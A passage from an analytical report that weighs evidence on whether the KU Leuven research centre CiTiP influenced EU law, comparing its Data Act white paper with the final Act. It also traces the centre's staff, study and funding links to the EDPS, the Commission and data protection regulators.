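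The final Article 8(6) refers to the confidentiality rules, now in Articles 4(6) and 5(9), and no longer mentions Article 6. Article 6(2)(c) also requires the next company in the chain to protect trade secrets. CiTiP's researchers got what they asked for, but others had also called for changes to the article. As they acknowledge, a study for the Commission and another by Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine for the European Parliament had both recommended clarifying it, while the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Germany had suggested deleting it. Del Castillo Vera's draft added the missing references six weeks before the white paper appeared. CiTiP's blog series had started by mid-June, so a post could have reached the rapporteur in time, but the Max Planck statement came earlier, on 25 May.

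The other request was about false or exaggerated claims of trade secrecy. A court usually decides whether something is a trade secret after a dispute has begun. Under the Data Act the question comes up earlier, when a user asks for data, and the manufacturer controls that data and has a reason to call as much of it secret as possible. De Noyette and Margoni feared that manufacturers would use such claims to block legitimate requests, especially those to send data to a third party. They suggested "(informal) procedural guarantees" for users. They also asked whether the data holder should have to label its secrets, and where a user could challenge the label.

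The final text on EUR-Lex addresses most of this. The data holder must identify the data it considers secret and agree on proportionate protective measures with the user. If it withholds data because they can't agree, or because the user broke the agreement, it must give written reasons and notify a national authority. The user can complain to that authority, which must decide without undue delay. The two sides can also agree to go to a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. If the user wins there, the data holder pays the fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the data holder unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. This goes well beyond informal guarantees, although the body's decision binds the parties only if they agreed to that beforehand.

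But the lawmakers also gave manufacturers a new way to refuse. Under Article 4(8), a data holder can refuse a request in exceptional circumstances if it shows that it is "highly likely to suffer serious economic damage" despite the precautions. In a note on the draft agreement, the Council of the EU called this a "fine balance" between trade secrets and the Act's main objectives. Article 4(8) departs from the position of De Noyette and Margoni, who had preferred duties of confidentiality to a way out of sharing, and from Del Castillo Vera's draft, which had gone further and stated that data holders should not be able to refuse on these grounds.

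### Consistency between authorities

National authorities enforce the Data Act, and where personal data is involved they share the work with the data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR. The proposal required the cooperating authorities to ensure that they applied the Act consistently. Ducuing and Aliki Benmayor wanted to delete this duty. They argued that it could weaken the data protection authorities, whose job is to protect people, while the Data Act is meant to increase data sharing. An authority that must agree with others may give way to them. The EU treaties also guarantee the independence of data protection authorities, but the new authorities would have no such guarantee.

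The lawmakers kept the duty in Article 37(5) of the final Act, which requires the authorities to cooperate so that they apply the Act consistently and enforce it consistently with other EU and national law. Del Castillo Vera had also wanted more consistency, and had proposed a new article on mutual assistance to achieve it.

Other provisions reduce the risk that worried Ducuing and Benmayor. Under Article 1(5), data protection law prevails if it conflicts with the Data Act, and Article 37(3) leaves data protection authorities in charge where personal data protection is concerned. These rules deal better with open conflicts than with quiet pressure to compromise, which was closer to their concern.

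Ducuing and Benmayor had more success with a related request for more detailed rules on cooperation. A country with several authorities must now name one of them as "data coordinator" to help them work together. Here too the researchers had outside support. They quote Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General advising the EU's Court of Justice, who called in September 2022 for "clear rules on cooperation mechanisms" between competition and data protection authorities.

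### The database right

Since 1996 EU law has given the maker of a database a special right, the *sui generis* right, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The maker can then stop others from copying a substantial part of the database. The Court of Justice has held that money spent on creating the data, as opposed to obtaining it, doesn't count towards this investment. Creating and obtaining are hard to tell apart when the data comes from a sensor, which could be said either to create a temperature reading or to obtain a temperature that was already there. If manufacturers could claim the right for sensor data, they might use it to stop users from sharing that data.

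Article 35 of the proposal was meant to prevent this. It began with its purpose, roughly "in order not to hinder" users' rights to access and share data, and then stated that the database right did not apply to databases containing data from connected products. Margoni, Thomas Gils and Eyup Kun pointed out that a court could read the opening words as a condition, so that the exclusion would apply only where the database right hindered those users' rights. They suggested moving the words to the preamble.

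The final Data Act adopted the request. The adopted article, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter X- Sui generis right under Directive 96/9/EC (Art. 43)*, drops the opening words and rules out the database right for data "obtained from or generated by" any product or service that the Act covers. Recital 112 states the purpose. The article still ends with some of the old wording, "in particular in relation to Articles 4 and 5 thereof", but "in particular" makes it hard to argue that the exclusion is limited to those articles.

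Del Castillo Vera had mostly left this chapter to other committees, so the September draft doesn't show when the change entered the negotiations. When they discuss this article, the three researchers cite a May 2022 opinion by the European Copyright Society on parts of the proposal. Their other requests about databases had less success. They wanted the article to state that data from connected products is "created" and had never been protected by the database right. They also warned that putting "obtained" and "generated" side by side blurred the court's distinction, but the final text still uses both words.

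### Why the matches don't show influence

Three of the six requests were adopted and two were partly adopted. These six aren't a random sample, and some of the other eleven did worse. For instance, the contributors suggested that the law might not need different rules for responding to an emergency, preventing one and recovering from one. The final text on EUR-Lex distinguishes them more sharply, and allows public bodies to demand personal data only to respond to an emergency. The contributors also asked what makes a cybersecurity incident "major" enough to be an emergency. Article 2(29) sets no threshold, but requires an official declaration or finding that there is an emergency.

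Recital 6 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Data Act* (2023) favours general rights of access and use over exclusive rights, which is close to the white paper's "no to data property". This is the broadest agreement between the two texts, but it is the weakest evidence of CiTiP's influence, because the Commission's proposal had contained almost the same sentence eight months before CiTiP's researchers supported that choice.

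Many of the requests also concerned poor drafting, which competent lawyers tend to notice independently. The institutions' own lawyers could have spotted the wrong cross-reference in Article 8(6) without help. Politically contentious requests are a better test of influence, because somebody had a reason to oppose them. The contributors wanted to limit manufacturers' ways to avoid sharing data and to drop the duty of consistency. The final Act did neither, although it gave users new safeguards.

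An unusual phrase that appeared first in the white paper and then in an amendment would be stronger evidence of influence, because coincidence would be less likely. The white paper offered ready-made wording to describe product data as "created", but lawmakers did not use it. Given the timing, the white paper could have influenced the changes concerning public authorities and the opening words on databases. A participant's account, or drafts from the months after October 2022, might show whether it influenced either.

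### Citations in official documents

The European Parliament draft cites no academic work, and its explanatory statement credits no outside expert. The draft is older than the white paper, so it could at most have mentioned the blog posts. The adopted Act names official bodies that gave opinions, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Central Bank, but no scholars. This omission is weak evidence about CiTiP's influence, because EU laws don't normally cite research.

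Academic citations are more common in Commission staff's impact assessments and in studies commissioned by Parliament. For the Data Act, however, the Commission published its impact assessment with the proposal, and Leistner and Antoine finished their study for Parliament before the white paper came out, so neither document could cite it. Guidelines, court opinions or the staff documents behind the Digital Omnibus could still cite it, and earlier documents could cite CiTiP's older work, such as its white paper on the Data Governance Act. The legislative texts don't show whether any of them do.

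The white paper's citations show that EU institutions also influenced CiTiP. Ducuing and colleagues relied on the data protection authorities' joint opinion, the Commission's study of trade secrets, Leistner and Antoine's work for Parliament and Rantos's opinion. Several of their requests repeat or develop points from these sources, which EU institutions had already published or paid for, so officials could have reached the same conclusions without the white paper.

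## Which people, studies and funds link CiTiP to the EU institutions?

Public records show some of CiTiP's links to the EU institutions, although EU laws don't list the scholars who influenced them. Biographies and staff directories show where former researchers now work. Commissioned studies identify the authority that ordered them, and the Data Act white paper lists its contributors' grants.

### From Leuven to the EDPS

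Brendan Van Alsenoy's career is the best-documented link. He joined ICRI, CiTiP's predecessor, in March 2007 and began a doctorate in January 2011, according to European Law Blog. In 2012 he helped the OECD revise its 1980 Privacy Guidelines. He defended the doctorate in 2016 and was a legal adviser and acting head of unit at the Belgian data protection authority before joining the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), according to an undated biography from Brussels Privacy Hub.

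The doctorate was about who is responsible when several organisations handle the same personal data. EU law distinguishes the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, from the "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. When a hospital stores records with a cloud company, the hospital is normally the controller and the cloud company the processor. The distinction is much harder to apply when ten hospitals and a research institute pool their records, and a patient who wants a mistake corrected needs to know which of them to ask. New EU data laws keep raising this problem, so knowledge of it is useful for reviewing those laws.

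EDPS's *Brendan Van Alsenoy* lists him as Deputy Head of Unit "Policy & Consultation". The organisation chart from EDPS (2026) shows that on 1 January 2026 he was still deputy to Anna Buchta, who headed the unit, by then called "Policy and Legislative Consultation". Five months later, the EU's official directory, Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Whoiswho* (2026), listed him as acting head. It listed 16 people in the unit, including specialists in digital regulation, justice and home affairs, and international cooperation.

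The unit's work follows from Article 42 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, under which the Commission must consult the EDPS when it proposes a law that affects the protection of personal data. Staff compare the proposal with data protection law and recommend changes in an opinion, which the EDPS publishes. On especially important proposals, the Commission can also consult the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the EDPS and EDPB then write a joint opinion. Parliament and the Council may ignore the advice, but they receive it while still working on the text.

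The EDPS's *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026) counts 31 such opinions in 2025, including joint ones, against a target of 25. Press Club Brussels reports a record 145 responses to legislative consultations. Most of the difference is probably because the EDPS also sends shorter formal comments and gives informal advice on early drafts. Outsiders rarely see the informal advice, although it comes when a draft is easiest to change.

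Van Alsenoy, who trained at CiTiP, therefore holds a senior position in a small unit that the Commission has to consult. He brought expertise there and presumably knows whom to contact in Leuven. The connection was closer for a time, when he was an EDPS legal officer and, according to Brussels Privacy Hub, "currently a senior affiliated researcher" at CiTiP. None of this shows that an EDPS opinion contains an idea from the centre. Several people work on an opinion, and the institution issues it in its own name. Even if an opinion repeated an argument from his doctorate, the argument would be his own, and CiTiP could take credit only for training him.

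A 2025 EDPS decision allows senior staff to hold scheduled bilateral meetings with interest representatives only if those representatives are in the EU's transparency register. The EDPS must also publish details of the meetings, which makes these contacts easier to trace. The rule may cover a university that lobbies for a change in the law, but it doesn't cover a chat between former colleagues at a conference.

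### Moves to the Commission and into the centre

Julie Baloup co-wrote the 2021 white paper on the Data Governance Act. The 2022 paper by Ducuing and colleagues lists Baloup's affiliation as "European Commission, Belgium". It gives no department or job title, so it doesn't show whether Baloup worked on the Data Act there.

The entry is still a little awkward, because the white paper presented its recommendations as "external and independent scientific input" to lawmaking. Baloup's chapter covered the proposed duty of cloud companies to protect non-personal data from foreign governments, and compared it with the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad. One of its headings is "Will this be workable?", so the chapter didn't simply promote the proposal. Baloup may also have written an earlier version before changing jobs, since the paper grew out of blog posts. But one of the 18 contributors was at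 the Commission, so the paper was not entirely external.

Kasper Drazewski moved in the other direction, from policy work to research. CERN's short biography, *Kasper Drazewski*, describes earlier work on imbalances of power and knowledge in digital societies, some of it connected with the Commission's "digital fairness" review of consumer law. Drazewski then joined CiTiP as a senior researcher. The biography doesn't list the Commission as the employer, and other organisations also contributed to that review. Someone who has followed a review closely can tell academic colleagues which evidence officials ask for and when they stop accepting it. That could help with any work CiTiP does on the Digital Fairness Act, though a single appointment is little evidence of how the centre will use that knowledge.

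### The Facebook study

Commissioned research is a more direct route, because the client expects to use the results. In 2015 the Belgian Privacy Commission, then the national data protection regulator, commissioned a study of Facebook's new terms and privacy policy. *From social media service to advertising network* (Van Alsenoy, Verdoodt and colleagues, 2015) brought together lawyers from ICRI/CIR (the joint name of CiTiP's two predecessors), media researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and computer security specialists from KU Leuven. The study built on two earlier projects funded by a Flemish innovation agency. Van Alsenoy later worked for the regulator.

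The researchers found problems in most parts of Facebook's terms. Facebook used people's behaviour to choose advertisements unless they opted out, and the researchers argued that silence is not valid consent. Several contract terms broke EU consumer law, as they had in 2013. Users also had no single place to see all the data Facebook held about them.

The finding with the clearest consequences concerned "social plug-ins", such as the Like button on a news site. When someone opens a page with such a button, the browser fetches the button from Facebook and sends along any Facebook cookie already on the device. Facebook can learn which page the person is reading, even if they never click the button. Article 5(3) of the EU's e-Privacy Directive requires free and informed consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. Van Alsenoy and colleagues concluded that Facebook's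 tracking broke this rule for users and non-users alike. The case was especially strong for non-users, because they had never agreed to Facebook's terms.

The timing suggests that the regulator used the analysis it had commissioned, though it might have reached the same view alone. The researchers published a first draft on 23 February 2015 and a revised chapter on plug-ins on 31 March. Clifford Chance's *Belgian Privacy Commission finds tracking of surfers by Facebook breaches privacy regulations* (2015) reports that on 13 May the regulator issued recommendations on the same practice and threatened to go to court if Facebook didn't follow them.

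The commission also gave the findings more public authority. The researchers wrote that the views were solely their own and that the text was provisional, but The Next Web's headline, *Facebook’s privacy policy breaches European law, says watchdog* (2015), attributed their conclusion to the regulator.

Facebook replied that the report contained factual errors and that its authors had never contacted the company, but admitted that they had found a bug that had sent cookies to some people who weren't on Facebook. The regulator could not impose fines but could go to court, as some of the study's co-authors explained in a post for LSE. It sued Facebook in June 2015. That November a Brussels court ordered Facebook to stop tracking Belgian non-users or pay 250,000 euros a day. An appeal court overturned the order in 2016, ruling that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction over Facebook's Irish company.

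The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in June 2021 on when a national authority may sue a company whose lead regulator is in another country (case C-645/19). The Belgian study helped to start the case, although the researchers had not been asked about this point of procedure. The study had a European audience from the beginning. The Privacy Commission belonged to a task force on Facebook made up of EU data protection authorities, according to EFF, an American digital rights group, and was working with regulators in the Netherlands, Germany, France and Spain.

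### The media pluralism study

The strongest documented link to a particular EU law is a study that the Commission paid for through a tender in 2021. CiTiP was one of four partners. The others were the media research group SMIT in Brussels, the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), and the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom at the European University Institute in Florence, which led the project, according to IViR.

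For the European Commission's *Study on media plurality and diversity online* (2022), the partners mapped national laws and industry practices and assessed how well they worked. One of the study's two topics was "prominence", meaning how easily people can find content of general interest, such as public news, on a smart TV or a platform. Greater prominence can lead people to see more varied content, but the partners found it hard to measure how much the industry's current practices achieve, because algorithms choose much of what people see and researchers lack access to the data.

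The other topic was economic concentration. Advertising money was moving online, and the major platforms had far better access to consumer data than anyone else. The partners suggested ways to measure pluralism and discussed what the EU could do under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules for the internal market. According to Mirovni institut's *The European Commission published a study on media pluralism and diversity online*, the main message was a warning that pluralism needs as much protection online as offline.

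The Commission published the study on 16 September 2022, the day it proposed the European Media Freedom Act, a law to protect the independence and diversity of the media. It wrote that it had taken the study's considerations into account in preparing the Act. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which sets out the evidence for the proposal, cites the study as "forthcoming" in a footnote on the meaning of media pluralism, so officials had the text before the public did. Of the four steps that separate access from influence, the study reaches citation in an official document, and the Commission comes close to crediting it with an effect.

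The study's effect is less clear. The Commission's president had announced the Act in September 2021, and Parliament had been calling for action on media pluralism since 2013. The decision to legislate therefore didn't depend on the study, though the study could still have affected the details. The final Act resembles the work on concentration in that it relies on Article 114 and requires national rules for judging whether a media merger would harm pluralism. It does less on prominence, mostly leaving the choice to national governments.

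CiTiP's own share is even harder to identify. The impact assessment also relies on the Media Pluralism Monitor, the Florence centre's regular survey of risks to the media, so the project's leader had a second and probably stronger route to the same officials. The Commission released the study together with its proposal, so critics could not use the findings beforehand to argue for a different one.

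### A study for the data protection authorities

The EDPB also buys legal research, such as *Legal study on Government access to data in third countries* (Czarnocki, Kun and colleagues, 2021), which examined how far the governments of China, India and Russia can access personal data that companies hold. KU Leuven's repository lists five authors, including Eyup Kun, who was a doctoral researcher at CiTiP when the Data Act white paper came out a year later.

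The need for the study came from *Schrems II*, a July 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice. A European company that sends customer data abroad often relies on a contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Since the judgment, the company must also check whether the law of the recipient's country lets the recipient keep that promise. If the police there can secretly demand all the data, the contract offers little protection. Data protection authorities may later have to decide whether a transfer was lawful, and few of them employ specialists in Russian or Indian surveillance law.

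Studies such as the EDPB's *Legal study on government access to data in third countries* (2021) can affect decisions without changing legislation. According to this study's disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and may differ from the Board's official position, and the Board doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate. An authority that stopped a data transfer to China could use the study as a starting point, but would itself have to establish the facts and defend its decision.

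### EU money and independence

Six of the 18 people on the Data Act white paper's contributor list name an EU research project as a source of funding: Maria Avramidou, Aliki Benmayor, Elisabetta Biasin, Eyup Kun, Luca Schirru and Daniela Spajić. Others had grants from KU Leuven or the Research Foundation – Flanders, and a few name no funder. CiTiP was a member of the Data Spaces Support Centre, a Commission-funded project that works out common requirements and good practice for European data spaces. Thomas Margoni, one of the white paper's editors, led KU Leuven's part in the project.

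There is a good case for such ties. Lawyers in these projects work with hospitals, transport companies and engineers, and see where a legal definition fails in practice. Biasin, for example, worked on a project about computer simulation in medicine, and her chapter showed that a hospital might not count as the holder of its own scanner data. Most of the six projects were about other subjects, such as the security of online shops or critical infrastructure. Outside experts also evaluate applications for EU research grants, so an official who dislikes a paper can't simply cancel its author's funding.

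A centre that regularly applies for Commission money may avoid offending the Commission, even if nobody tells it to. Researchers may choose safer topics, or suggest fixes to a proposal instead of asking whether the EU needs it at all.

The white paper gives some support to both views. All 17 recommendations ask for changes or clarifications, and some are blunt. The paper calls Article 8(6) "not well coordinated" with the rest of the proposal and asks whether the EU's approach to data intermediaries was a missed opportunity. Some of the criticism comes from EU-funded researchers. Benmayor co-wrote the request to delete the authorities' duty of consistency, and Kun co-wrote the chapter on the faults in the database article. Their chapters are at least as critical as the one on trade secrets, whose authors list no EU project grant of their own. However, Margoni, who co-wrote the chapters on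 trade secrets and databases, led the work for the Data Spaces Support Centre.

But the criticism is mostly about how to carry out the Commission's plan. The white paper supports the plan itself and gives its strongest praise to data spaces, calling the EU's approach "innovative, inspired, far-reaching". The Commission was paying the centre to support this policy. The contributors may well have admired data spaces before they received any money for them, since people tend to join projects they believe in. The paper discloses the membership before its first chapter, so readers can discount the praise.
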